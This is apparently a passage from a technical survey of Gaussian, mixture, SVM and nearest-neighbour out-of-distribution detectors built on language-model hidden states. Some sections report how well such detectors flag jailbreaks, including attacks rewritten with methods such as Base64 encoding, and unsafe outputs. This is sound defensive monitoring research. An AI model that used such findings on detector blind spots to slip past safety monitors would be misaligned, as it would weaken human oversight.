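In single precision, a full covariance matrix takes 2.4 megabytes for 768 coordinates and 67 megabytes for 4,096. Full matrices for all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B take about 2.1 gigabytes, while diagonal matrices take half a megabyte. A low-rank-plus-diagonal matrix with ten patterns needs about 45,000 numbers per layer for 4,096 coordinates. *MDN-VJEPA* (2026), which predicts a mixture of Gaussians in a high-dimensional space, uses diagonal covariance by default and offers the low-rank form as an extension.

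Fitting the Gaussian takes little compute compared with running the language model on the reference text. It can use running sums of the vectors and their products, so the individual vectors and products don't need to be stored. *MM++* reports a calibration time of 16 seconds for the single-layer image detector and 55 seconds for its own method.

Scoring a vector requires multiplying it by a $D\times D$ matrix. At 4,096 coordinates, this takes about 17 million multiplications, roughly 0.2% of the number an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process one token. The added computation is negligible if only the last token or a pooled vector is scored, but scoring every token at all 32 layers would add nearly 7%.

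Software usually avoids inverting the covariance matrix by splitting it into a triangular matrix times its own transpose (a Cholesky factorisation), which is faster and more accurate. This fails when rounding makes an eigenvalue zero or negative. *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) therefore raises very small eigenvalues to a minimum and, if the factorisation still fails, adds a small amount to the diagonal. These adjustments let the factorisation succeed, but unlike a well-chosen $\alpha$, they do little to reduce the estimation error.

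### Choosing between full and diagonal

The number of vectors the full matrix needs to beat the diagonal one depends mainly on the correlations between coordinates. Suppose all 768 coordinates have variance 1, every pair has the same correlation, and we judge each score by how many standard deviations an anomaly adds to it. If the anomaly breaks the usual pattern by raising some coordinates and lowering others by the same total, the unregularised full matrix overtakes the diagonal one at about 850 vectors when the correlation is 0.1, and at about 8,500 when it is 0.01. With no correlation, the diagonal matrix is always at least as good, because the full one only adds noise.

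At 4,096 coordinates and a correlation of 0.1, the crossover comes at about 4,200 vectors, just above the minimum needed to invert the covariance matrix. Wide models therefore need more text mainly to make the matrix invertible. Shrinkage removes that minimum and can make correlations useful with fewer vectors, as it did with 60 on ROSTD.

Which matrix does better also depends on the direction of the anomaly. If all the coordinates rise together, the deviation follows the direction of greatest variance, and the full matrix gives it very little weight. The diagonal matrix then does better however much reference text there is. Shrinkage barely helps, because it only multiplies a large eigenvalue by about $1-\alpha$. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls this a "whitening pathology".

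Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran the largest relevant test on current language models in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and used the hidden state of the last response token. For Llama-3-8B, that is about 50 vectors per coordinate, so the inflation would be only about 2% if nearly all of them went into the fit. A single Gaussian with full covariance separated unsafe from safe examples with an AUROC of 0.913 and caught 41% of the unsafe ones at a false positive rate of 5%. With this much data, estimation error can't account for most of the misses. They did not test a single diagonal Gaussian, so it is unclear how much the correlations contribute at this width.

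Without OOD examples, one can compare covariance matrices by the average log density they give to held-out ordinary text. The comparison has to include the term $\tfrac{1}{2}\log|\Sigma|$, since otherwise a matrix could score higher simply by overestimating every variance. The matrix with the highest average best describes ordinary text and is usually a sensible choice, although a different one may be better at detecting a particular kind of anomaly.

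## Mixtures and background Gaussians

A single Gaussian describes ordinary text as one cloud of vectors, densest at its centre. If the reference text covers unrelated topics, its vectors may form several clouds with little between them. A Gaussian mixture describes each cloud with its own Gaussian. A background Gaussian describes general text instead. Subtracting an input's distance to the background Gaussian from its distance to the reference Gaussian makes the detector less sensitive to features that would be unusual in any text.

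### What a mixture can represent

A mixture of $K$ Gaussians, called components, has the density

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$ is the Gaussian density with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, and the weights $\pi_k$ are positive and add up to 1. The score is again $-\log p(x)$.

Suppose that along one direction half the reference vectors lie around −5 and half around 5, each group with variance 1. A single Gaussian fitted to these vectors has mean 0 and variance 26, so a vector at 0 has a squared distance of 0, the lowest possible, although hardly any reference vectors lie there. Under a two-component mixture with one Gaussian per group, the density at 5 is about 134,000 times the density at 0.

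In a hidden state with 768 coordinates, random variation along the other directions partly hides this gap. If the two topics differ only along that one direction, the AUROC for detecting vectors in the middle is just below 0.5 with a single Gaussian and about 0.66 with the mixture. If the groups were at −10 and 10, the mixture would reach about 0.96. The groups therefore have to be far apart relative to their width before a mixture helps much with text that falls between them.

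Components can also share a centre and differ in width, which lets a mixture fit data with more extreme vectors than a Gaussian would produce. Dividing each vector by its length before the fit may be a simpler remedy. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) examined 44 image models and found that vector lengths vary far more than the Gaussian model implies, and that dividing by length consistently improved detection.

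A single threshold on the negative log density can work poorly when the topics' clouds of vectors differ in width. If one topic's vectors spread twice as widely as another's in all 768 directions, its ordinary texts score about 532 higher, while the scores within each topic have a standard deviation of only about 20. The threshold would then produce false alarms only on the wide topic and miss all but the most extreme outliers near the narrow one. The squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component avoids this because it omits the covariance determinants, but a very wide component then gives short distances to almost any vector.

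### Fitting a mixture and choosing its size

If we knew which component each vector came from, we could compute each component's mean and covariance as before. Expectation-maximisation (EM) starts from a guess, often from a simple clustering method such as k-means, and alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the probability that vector $x_i$ came from component $k$:

$$r_{ik} = \frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x_i;\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}$$

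The maximisation step recomputes the components, weighting every vector by these probabilities:

$$N_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ik}, \quad \pi_k = \frac{N_k}{n}, \quad \mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ik}\,x_i, \quad \Sigma_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_{ik}(x_i-\mu_k)(x_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

No round of EM lowers the likelihood of the reference vectors, and the procedure stops when the likelihood barely rises. The result depends on the starting guess, so people usually run EM several times from different guesses and keep the best fit. A component can also collapse onto a single vector, where its variance goes to zero and its density grows without limit. To prevent this, software such as scikit-learn adds a small constant to the variances.

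The likelihood can't determine the number of components, because extra components nearly always raise it. As with the choice between covariance matrices, the simplest check is the average log density on held-out documents. Another common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises every parameter:

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + p\log n$$

Here $L$ is the likelihood of the reference vectors, $p$ is the number of parameters, and the model with the lowest BIC is preferred. For 15,100 vectors with 768 coordinates, one more full-covariance component adds about 296,000 parameters, so it lowers the BIC only if it raises the average log density per vector by more than 94. A diagonal component needs to raise it by only about 0.5. BIC assumes that the vectors are independent, but vectors for tokens in the same sentence are not, so it is safer to compare models on held-out documents.

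### Sixteen covariance matrices from 15,100 tokens

The reference text in the BLiMP experiment has 1,000 sentences with 15.1 tokens each. If the components share these tokens equally, the earlier formula gives the following inflation of distances for new text:

| Components | Token vectors per component | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,100 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 7,550 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 3,775 | 1.26 |
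| 8 | 1,888 | 1.69 |
| 16 | 944 | 5.44 |

If the vectors were split equally among sixteen components, each component would have barely more than the 769 needed for an invertible covariance matrix. Components are rarely equal in size, so some of the sixteen may well have had fewer.

Such small components also make it hard for EM to correct a bad initial division of the vectors. Suppose two components are each fitted to 944 vectors from exactly the same kind of text. A vector's squared distance averages 768 from the component it helped to fit, but about 4,200 from the other. EM therefore assigns the vector to its current component with near certainty, and the initial division hardly changes.

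This is a likely explanation for the drop in BLiMP accuracy between eight and sixteen components, but Li and colleagues did not test it. One could test it by refitting the sixteen components to 10,000 sentences, which would reduce the inflation factor to about 1.09. If accuracy recovered, too little data would probably have been the cause.

### Cheaper components

*scikit-learn* and similar software offer several covariance options. *An Open-Access Benchmark of Statistical and Machine-Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025), which uses battery data, lists four: each component can have its own full, diagonal or spherical matrix, or all components can share one "tied" matrix. A tied matrix is estimated from all 15,100 vectors, and each extra component adds only a mean and a weight.

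Diagonal components are nearly as cheap. About 190 of them have as many parameters as one full Gaussian, and with 80 vectors each, the standard error of a variance would be about 16%. Together they can represent some of the correlations, because the covariance of the whole mixture is

$$\Sigma = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\Sigma_k + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(\mu_k-\mu)(\mu_k-\mu)^\top$$

If every $\Sigma_k$ is diagonal, so is the first sum. The second has rank at most $K-1$, so the total has the low-rank-plus-diagonal form. Eleven diagonal components can therefore match a covariance matrix with ten patterns of coordinates that move together, but they may not match the density. If the ten patterns vary independently, even one component for each combination of high and low values would require 1,024 components. Diagonal mixtures suit text that falls into separate groups, while a single full covariance matrix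 is better for correlations that hold across all the text.

Reducing the dimension also makes it practical to use components with full covariance. *Act, Think or Abstain* (2026), which looks for situations unfamiliar to a robot's control model, projects the vectors onto 64 principal components before fitting a mixture. It then scores a new vector by its Mahalanobis distance to the closest mixture component. In 64 dimensions, 944 vectors per mixture component would give an inflation of less than 8%.

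### Known classes and discovered clusters

When the reference text has class labels, EM is unnecessary because the labels give each example's mixture component. The class-conditional detector is a mixture of this kind in which all classes share one covariance matrix. It scores an input by its distance to the nearest class mean.

*AdaptiveGuard* applies this with two classes. Its prompt filter is a small GPT-2 model trained on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts, all shorter than 100 characters. The detector averages the token vectors at the second-to-last layer and flags a prompt if its distance to the nearer class mean exceeds the 99th percentile of the training prompts' distances. The test set contained 1,050 jailbreaks, made by rewriting unsafe prompts with ten attack methods such as Base64 encoding, and 954 ordinary prompts, some safe and some unsafe.

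The detector caught 95.5% of the jailbreaks, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks, for an F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) of 96.1%. It outperformed an energy score, a likelihood ratio and an ensemble. Elsewhere the paper gives the number of detected jailbreaks as 992, which would be 94.5%. The figures imply about 33 false alarms, or 3.5% of the ordinary prompts, although a threshold at the 99th percentile should flag only 1% of them. Setting the threshold on the same vectors used in the fit would produce such an excess.

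These results don't show how well the distance works on an ordinary language model. The GPT-2 filter's training data included 17,176 jailbreak prompts as examples of outliers, and an extra loss term pushed their scores away from those of ordinary prompts. The means and covariance are estimated from ordinary prompts alone, but the vectors come from a model already trained to separate jailbreaks from ordinary prompts. The paper also doesn't compare using two means with using one. After whitening, the two versions differ only along the line between the class means, so the second mean may have contributed little.

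*TrajGuard* also models harmless and malicious text separately, but gives each its own covariance matrix. This lets the two groups differ in shape, though each matrix has to be estimated from a smaller sample.

Labels have an advantage over clusters found by EM or k-means because someone chose them for a purpose. The clusters may follow topic, length or format, whichever separates the vectors most, but they can still be informative. Chen and colleagues clustered safe text and found that unsafe examples fell mostly into a few of the clusters. With a small labelled sample, they could adjust the score separately for each cluster. They also warned that too many clusters make the covariance estimates unstable.

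### Subtracting a background distance

A page of part numbers or a transcript full of spelling errors may be far from the mean of almost any reference text. The relative Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by subtracting the squared distance to a background Gaussian with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = d^2(x) - d_0^2(x), \qquad d_0^2(x) = (x-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(x-\mu_0)$$

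Half of this difference, plus a constant, equals the logarithm of the ratio of the background density to the reference density. A positive difference means that the input is further from the reference text than from general text, with each distance measured relative to the spread of that body of text.

Suppose both means are 0 along one direction and a new vector deviates by 3. If both variances are 1, the two terms are both 9 and cancel. If the reference text has variance 1 and general text has variance 4, the difference is 9 − 2.25 = 6.75, so the deviation counts as unusual. If the variances are swapped, the difference is −6.75, and the same deviation makes the text look more in-distribution. The relative distance can therefore be negative, unlike an ordinary distance, and text unlike both corpora can get a low score.

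*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method for classifiers. It used the class-conditional distance and fitted the background Gaussian to the same training data without the labels, so it needed no extra text. In this version, most directions have no effect on the score, because the background covariance differs from the shared one only by the spread between the class means, which has rank at most $K-1$ for $K$ classes. After whitening with the shared covariance, the two distances have identical terms for every direction orthogonal to that spread. These terms cancel exactly, so at most $K-1$ directions affect the score.

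They tested photographs from 100 familiar classes and ten unfamiliar ones, and found that the plain distance separated the two groups along about 120 leading components, while the remaining components added mostly noise. Subtraction removed nearly all of this noise and raised the AUROC from 75% to 81%. The unfamiliar photographs were near-OOD, unlike the house numbers in Kamoi and Kobayashi's test, which could be detected using small-variance directions alone.

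For text, Ren and colleagues used the requests in CLINC150. With vectors from BERT before any fine-tuning, the relative distance raised AUROC from 75.48% to 91.98%. After fine-tuning on the intents, the plain distance reached 97.92% and the relative distance 97.62%. They suggest that fine-tuning makes most features useful for detection, so there is little to subtract. This fits the heatmaps by Podolskiy and colleagues, in which unfamiliar requests deviated beyond the first 150 components of a fine-tuned model. With 150 intents, the relative distance keeps at most 149 directions, so it may discard some of that signal.

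Without labels, the reference and background Gaussians in this version would be identical, so every score would be zero. A detector for general text therefore needs a second body of text.

### News articles and a web background

In their 2022 paper on summarisation and translation, Ren and colleagues took that second body of text from C4, a large collection of English web pages. They used 10,000 C4 documents and 10,000 of the BBC articles used to train the summarisation model. For each set, they fitted a full-covariance Gaussian to the pooled vectors from the model's encoder, which reads the input text.

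They also fitted a pair of Gaussians to the hidden states of the decoder, the part of the model that writes the summaries. The reference Gaussian used human-written summaries of BBC articles, and the background Gaussian used the model's own summaries of web pages from C4. Using model-written summaries avoids the need for human summaries of the web pages and puts some of the model's typical failures into the background data.

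For comparison, they trained a logistic regression to distinguish the same two sets of vectors. The table gives the AUROC for separating each dataset from new BBC articles. CNN/DailyMail and Newsroom contain news from other publishers, Reddit TIFU contains informal stories, and SAMSum contains chat dialogues.

| Score | CNN/DailyMail | Newsroom | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article: plain distance | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
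| Article: relative distance | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Article: logistic regression | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Summary: perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Summary: plain distance | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.985 |
| Summary: relative distance | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Summary: logistic regression | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.997 |

Subtraction helps most with news from other publishers, where the plain distance has the most room to improve. For CNN/DailyMail, scoring the summary instead of the article helps even more, raising the plain distance's AUROC from 0.651 to 0.944 without a background Gaussian. Ren and colleagues think this is because bad summaries, such as repeated or irrelevant text, look very different from human-written ones. Perplexity has an AUROC below 0.5 on the same dataset, so the model was usually more confident in its summaries of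 CNN and Daily Mail articles than in its summaries of BBC articles.

The comparison between plain and relative distance is unequal because the relative distance uses 10,000 extra background documents, which give an idea of what non-BBC text looks like. The logistic regression depends on these documents even more directly, since it learns to tell BBC articles from web pages, and news sites are part of the web. A fair test of a single Gaussian against these methods would need OOD text that doesn't resemble the background documents.

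The two methods that use C4 are closely related. If the reference and background Gaussians have the same covariance matrix, the quadratic terms in the relative distance cancel:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = 2(\mu_0-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \text{constant}$$

This score is linear, like a logistic regression's. With two different covariance matrices, the relative distance can have a curved boundary, but many more parameters must be estimated. The linear classifier did better on both news datasets, but the relative distance was better at placing other publishers' news between BBC articles and chat. The classifier gave both kinds of news similar scores.

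### Translation and the legal texts

For English–French translation, Ren and colleagues trained a model on data from WMT15, a public translation competition, and fitted each Gaussian to 100,000 examples. The examples for the background Gaussian came from ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web. The AUROCs below are for scores computed from the English input, except for perplexity, which is computed from the French output.

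| Test text | Plain distance | Relative distance | Logistic regression | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 2014 | 0.534 | 0.798 | 0.864 | 0.570 |
| Law | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.485 | 0.392 |
| Medical | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.813 | 0.363 |
| Koran | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.657 |
| Computing | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.928 | 0.343 |
| Film subtitles | 0.900 | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.359 |
| Reddit comments | 0.668 | 0.943 | 0.963 | 0.633 |

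The relative distance does better than the plain one on every test set except legal text, where it does worse than chance. Of the distinct words in the legal texts, 48.8% also appear in the training data, compared with 45.4% for held-out text from the training source. The model also translated the legal texts better than any other test set, including the held-out text. The legal texts are labeled as unusual because they come from a different collection, but they are hardly unusual for this model, so the low score may be due more to the label than to the detector.

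The choice of background matters somewhat. When Ren and colleagues replaced ParaCrawl with sentences from C4, the AUROC rose from 0.798 to 0.833 on the 2014 news and fell from 0.959 to 0.924 on computing text. On legal text it dropped further, to 0.269. Computing text fell from second place to fourth among the datasets, although they report that both backgrounds rank the datasets in the same order. They describe the method as robust to the choice of background, and both backgrounds clearly beat the plain distance on every dataset except law.

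### Deciding when to withhold a summary

An unusual article can still get a good summary, so refusing every OOD input would discard useful output. Ren and colleagues therefore tested whether the scores predict quality, a task they call selective generation. Human raters judged 100 summaries from each of four datasets. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ between each score and the ratings, with signs arranged so that higher is better. $\tau$ is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and about 0 when they are unrelated.

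| Score | BBC only | All four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the summary | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC articles, the relative distance barely predicts quality. Its correlation is higher over all four datasets partly because the distance differs between datasets, and the model summarises BBC articles best and chat worst. Perplexity shows the opposite pattern. It is useful for BBC articles, but its correlation with quality drops to 0.068 for chat. Adding the two scores' percentile ranks combines their strengths and requires no training on rated summaries. On translation, a similar combination raised the correlation with an automatic quality measure from 0.286 to 0.361.

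### Later results

In image tests, *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain distance detects near-OOD inputs poorly. The paper's adjustment to the covariance matrix improves both the plain and relative distances, so subtraction alone doesn't fix every problem with the covariance estimate.

Vazhentsev and colleagues used both distances to decide which answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to withhold as probably wrong. With one pooled vector per answer, both distances were usually no better than withholding answers at random. Scoring each token separately worked better on nearly all datasets, provided the reference tokens came from correct answers.

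They then trained regressions on the token-level scores from all layers, and report that the relative distance improved every version. For Llama, this holds for two of the three versions in their table. In the basic version, the relative distance improved the average rank across tasks from 4.75 to 3.69 (lower is better). When the regression also used the probability of the answer, the plain distance ranked slightly better, at 2.50 against 2.56. In the basic version, the relative distance did much better than the plain distance on summaries of BBC articles but worse on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

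Results are worse for hallucinations, which are statements without support in the given text or in what the model should know. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compares 46 scores on four datasets and three older models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2. The plain and relative distances were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model. The paper suggests that a hallucinated answer need not have unusual hidden states, because the model generates it in the same way as a correct one. If so, a better background corpus would not help much, since false answers would be about as close to the reference text as true ones.

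## One-class SVMs, nearest neighbours and learned detectors

A detector can draw a boundary around the reference vectors, measure the distance to the nearest ones, or use a neural network trained to recognise them, instead of modelling them with Gaussians. These methods can describe shapes that a single Gaussian can't, but published comparisons often change other things too, such as how the vectors are scaled or how the detector combines tokens.

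### How a one-class SVM works

A one-class SVM maps each vector $x$ to a vector $\Phi(x)$ in another space, usually one with many more dimensions. There it looks for a hyperplane that separates the mapped reference vectors from the origin by as wide a margin as possible:

$$\min_{w,\,\xi,\,\rho}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad w^\top\Phi(x_i)\ge\rho-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i\ge 0$$

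Here $w$ is the direction perpendicular to the hyperplane, $\rho$ sets its offset, and $\xi_i$ measures how far reference vector $i$ lies on the wrong side. The user sets the penalty for such vectors by choosing $\nu$ between 0 and 1.

In the solution, $w$ is a weighted sum of the mapped vectors. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and each lies between 0 and $1/(\nu n)$. The software never has to compute $\Phi$, because the solution depends only on the inner products $k(x,y)=\Phi(x)^\top\Phi(y)$, known as the kernel. The decision function is

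$$g(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,k(x_i,x)-\rho$$

A negative value means that the vector lies outside the boundary, and $-g(x)$ serves as the score.

Every reference vector outside the boundary has the maximum weight, $1/(\nu n)$. Since the weights add up to 1, there can be at most $\nu n$ such vectors. With 1,000 reference vectors and $\nu=0.05$, the SVM rejects at most 50 of them. At least 50 vectors must have a positive weight for the sum to reach 1. These vectors, called support vectors, are the only ones the detector needs to store.

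*Text-ADBench* (2025), a benchmark of anomaly detectors on language-model embeddings, uses the most common kernel, the radial one:

$$k(x,y)=\exp\bigl(-\gamma\lVert x-y\rVert^2\bigr)$$

A closely related method, support vector data description, encloses the reference data in a sphere. *Deep Anomaly Detection in Text* (2024) cites earlier tests in which this method performed slightly better than the one-class SVM. But with a radial kernel and matching settings, the two methods have the same solution, so the difference must come from the settings.

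### Why a radial kernel misses correlations

The radial kernel depends only on Euclidean distances. In two dimensions, an SVM with this kernel can still fit a tilted cloud of points, because it uses distances to many reference vectors, not just to their mean. With hundreds of coordinates and typical settings, it largely loses this ability.

The case $\nu=1$ shows why. All the weights are then equal, and the first part of $g(x)$ is the average similarity between $x$ and the reference vectors. If these follow a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ and there are very many of them, that average is proportional to the density of a wider Gaussian, with covariance

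$$\Sigma+\frac{1}{2\gamma}I$$

By default, scikit-learn sets $\gamma$ to $1/(Dv)$, where $D$ is the number of coordinates and $v$ is the variance of all the entries. If the coordinates have equal means, this setting adds a variance of $D/2$ times the average coordinate variance in every direction.

In the earlier example with two coordinates and a correlation of 0.9, the default adds 1 to each variance. The squared distances of (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) become about 1.6 and 4.1, compared with 2.4 and 45 under the true covariance matrix. With 768 coordinates, the default adds 384 times the average variance to each variance. This has the same effect on the ranking as shrinkage with $\alpha=0.997$, so the detector ranks texts almost exactly as a spherical Gaussian does.

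A larger $\gamma$ doesn't solve the problem. To detect deviations along a component with a tenth of the average variance, the kernel could add at most about that much variance. The similarity between two typical reference vectors would then be around $e^{-7680}$, which a computer rounds to zero. No realistic sample has enough vectors close to each other for such a narrow kernel.

This probably explains why the radial SVM scored 0.738 on BLiMP, close to the spherical Gaussian's 0.752. Li and colleagues used the default settings, including $\nu=0.5$, which gives all the weight to roughly the less typical half of the reference vectors. This may have lowered accuracy a little further.

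Whitening the vectors first would make the comparison fairer, because Euclidean distance between whitened vectors equals Mahalanobis distance between the original ones. *Unity is strength* (2021) whitens the vectors in a detector for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, and reports that this improves the one-class SVM. On BLiMP, whitening alone might bring the SVM close to the full-covariance Gaussian's 0.830. Tuning $\nu$ and $\gamma$ would then show whether a curved boundary improves detection further.

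### A tuned SVM on current models

Chen and colleagues came closest to running this test. They tried several values of $\nu$ and $\gamma$, with radial and linear kernels, on the hidden states of six language models. They standardised each coordinate but did not whiten the vectors. The table compares how well the SVM and a single full-covariance Gaussian detect unsafe examples. The last two columns give the share of these examples caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

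| Model | AUROC: Gaussian | AUROC: SVM | Caught: Gaussian | Caught: SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.756 | 0.756 | 26% | 22% |
| Ministral-8B | 0.892 | 0.829 | 46% | 69% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.913 | 0.841 | 41% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.914 | 0.885 | 46% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.843 | 0.850 | 42% | 57% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.901 | 0.886 | 64% | 51% |

With tuning, the SVM matches the Gaussian's AUROC on the smallest model and beats it on one other, but the Gaussian does better on the remaining four. Standardising the vectors gives the SVM the same information about scale as a diagonal Gaussian, but standardising doesn't account for correlations between dimensions, which may partly explain why the SVM does worse on most models.

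AUROC can be misleading here. On Ministral-8B, the SVM has a much lower AUROC but catches 1.5 times as many unsafe examples at the 5% threshold. Its ranking must be better among the most unusual examples and worse among the rest.

### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from a new vector to its $k$-th nearest reference vector. It assumes no particular shape for the data, which can form several separate clusters. However, it requires storing the reference vectors. In single precision, 100,000 vectors with 1,024 coordinates take about 410 megabytes, compared with 4 megabytes for a covariance matrix.

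Like the radial SVM, the nearest-neighbour method uses Euclidean distance unless one whitens the vectors first. Random variation along hundreds of directions makes neighbours less informative. Among 15,100 independent vectors with 768 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, a typical vector's nearest neighbour is less than 10% closer to it than the average vector is. Real hidden states vary mostly along fewer directions, so their neighbours are more informative.

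Gaussian and more flexible density estimates often produce similar rankings. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.80 between the squared Mahalanobis distance and a density estimate that assumes no particular shape.

Ren and colleagues tested nearest neighbours in their 2022 summarisation study, with $k=1{,}000$ and every vector scaled to length 1. They conclude that the method is worse than the Mahalanobis distance, but their results on the articles are mixed. On CNN/DailyMail, nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.887, against 0.651 for the Mahalanobis distance. The method did worse on the other four datasets, but its average AUROC was still slightly higher, at 0.898 against 0.879. On the summaries, the Mahalanobis distance did better on every dataset.

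Hofmann and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours on CNN/DailyMail articles and got an AUROC of only 54.3%. Their Mahalanobis result, 69.0%, is close to that of Ren and colleagues, so the difference probably comes from $k$ or the scaling of the vectors. These settings would be hard to choose without outliers to test on.

### Deep SVDD and sparse features

Deep SVDD trains a small network $\phi_\theta$ to map the reference vectors close to a fixed point $c$:

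$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\phi_\theta(x_i)-c\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and the score of a new vector is its squared distance from $c$ after the mapping. The network is meant to learn what the reference vectors have in common, so that vectors without those features land away from $c$. A linear version restricted to perpendicular directions of length 1 would pick the directions along which the reference vectors vary least, which are also the directions the Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily. The main danger is that the network learns to send every input to $c$. The original design leaves out the network's constant terms to make this harder.

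Deep SVDD's results vary greatly. In Chen and colleagues' tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.389 to 0.665 across six models and was below chance on three of them. On Llama-3-8B, the standard deviation over five training runs was 0.183. But it beat the Mahalanobis distance on the articles in Hofmann and colleagues' summarisation tests. Its performance seems to depend heavily on the details of training, whereas a Gaussian fitted twice to the same vectors gives the same scores.

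Chen and colleagues had more success with sparse autoencoders. These networks represent each hidden state as a combination of a few features, in this case drawn from 16,384. The simpler detector sorts the safe examples into clusters, keeps only the features that are active most often, and measures the distance to the nearest cluster centre. A second version learns which features to keep in each cluster and measures how badly a small autoencoder specific to that cluster reconstructs the hidden state.

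Over the five larger models, the two versions had average AUROCs of 0.904 and 0.909, compared with 0.893 for the single Gaussian. Nearly all of the second version's lead came from GPT-OSS-20B. On the other four models, its AUROC was within 0.004 of the Gaussian's. The improvement was larger at a false positive rate of 5%, where the second version caught 62% of unsafe examples on average and the Gaussian caught 48%. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples caught 94%.

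### How averaging hides unusual tokens

All of these methods score one vector at a time. If that vector is the average over a text's tokens, no density estimate can recover the information lost in averaging. Hofmann and colleagues introduced a detector called AP-OOD in February 2026 to address this problem.

They illustrate it with two-token texts in which each token's vector has two coordinates. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. In unusual texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average to about (0, 0), so a detector that receives only the average can't distinguish them.

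In this example, a single Gaussian works perfectly well if it scores the tokens separately. The covariance matrix of the familiar tokens is

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 1\\ 1 & 1.01\end{pmatrix}$$

The distribution's variance along the direction (1, −1) is only 0.01. With the full covariance matrix, the squared distance is about 1 for a token at (1, 1) and 200 for a token at (1, −1). With a diagonal covariance matrix, it is about 2 for both, so distinguishing the two tokens requires modelling the correlation.

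Scoring tokens separately has the opposite weakness. If both tokens in a text were near (1, 1), each would look ordinary on its own, although no familiar text contains two such tokens. The text's average, also near (1, 1), would show that the text is unusual.

### Attention pooling

AP-OOD replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a text with token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_S$, which form the columns of a matrix $Z$, and a learned vector $w$, called a query, the pooled vector is

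$$\bar z=\sum_{s=1}^{S}p_s z_s,\qquad p_s=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top z_s)}{\sum_{r=1}^{S}\exp(\beta\,w^\top z_r)}$$

Tokens that point in the direction of $w$ get more weight, and $\beta$ controls how much more. In matrix form, $\bar z=Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w)$. AP-OOD pools all the reference tokens, $\tilde Z$, in the same way and compares the two results along $w$. It does this for $M$ queries, known as heads, and adds up the squared differences:

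$$d^2(Z,\tilde Z)=\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Bigl(w_j^\top Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta Z^\top w_j)-w_j^\top\tilde Z\,\text{softmax}(\beta\tilde Z^\top w_j)\Bigr)^2$$

In the two-token example, one head with $w=(1,1)$ and $\beta=1$ is enough to tell familiar and unusual texts apart. For a familiar text, the products $w^\top z_s$ are 2 and −2, so the first token gets a weight of 0.982 and the pooled value is 1.93. Pooling all the reference tokens gives the same value, so the distance is 0. For an unusual text, both products are 0, so the pooled value is 0 and the squared distance is 3.7.

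The Mahalanobis distance is a special case. If $\beta=0$, all the weights are $1/S$ and pooling becomes plain averaging. Suppose also that there are as many heads as coordinates, the texts have equal lengths, and $w_j=u_j/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, where $u_j$ is the $j$th principal component and $\lambda_j$ is its variance. Then head $j$ adds $\bigl(u_j^\top(\bar z-\mu)\bigr)^2/\lambda_j$, and these terms sum to the squared Mahalanobis distance of the averaged vector, as shown earlier.

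AP-OOD learns its queries from the reference texts by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}d^2(Z_i,\tilde Z)-\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log\lVert w_j\rVert^2$$

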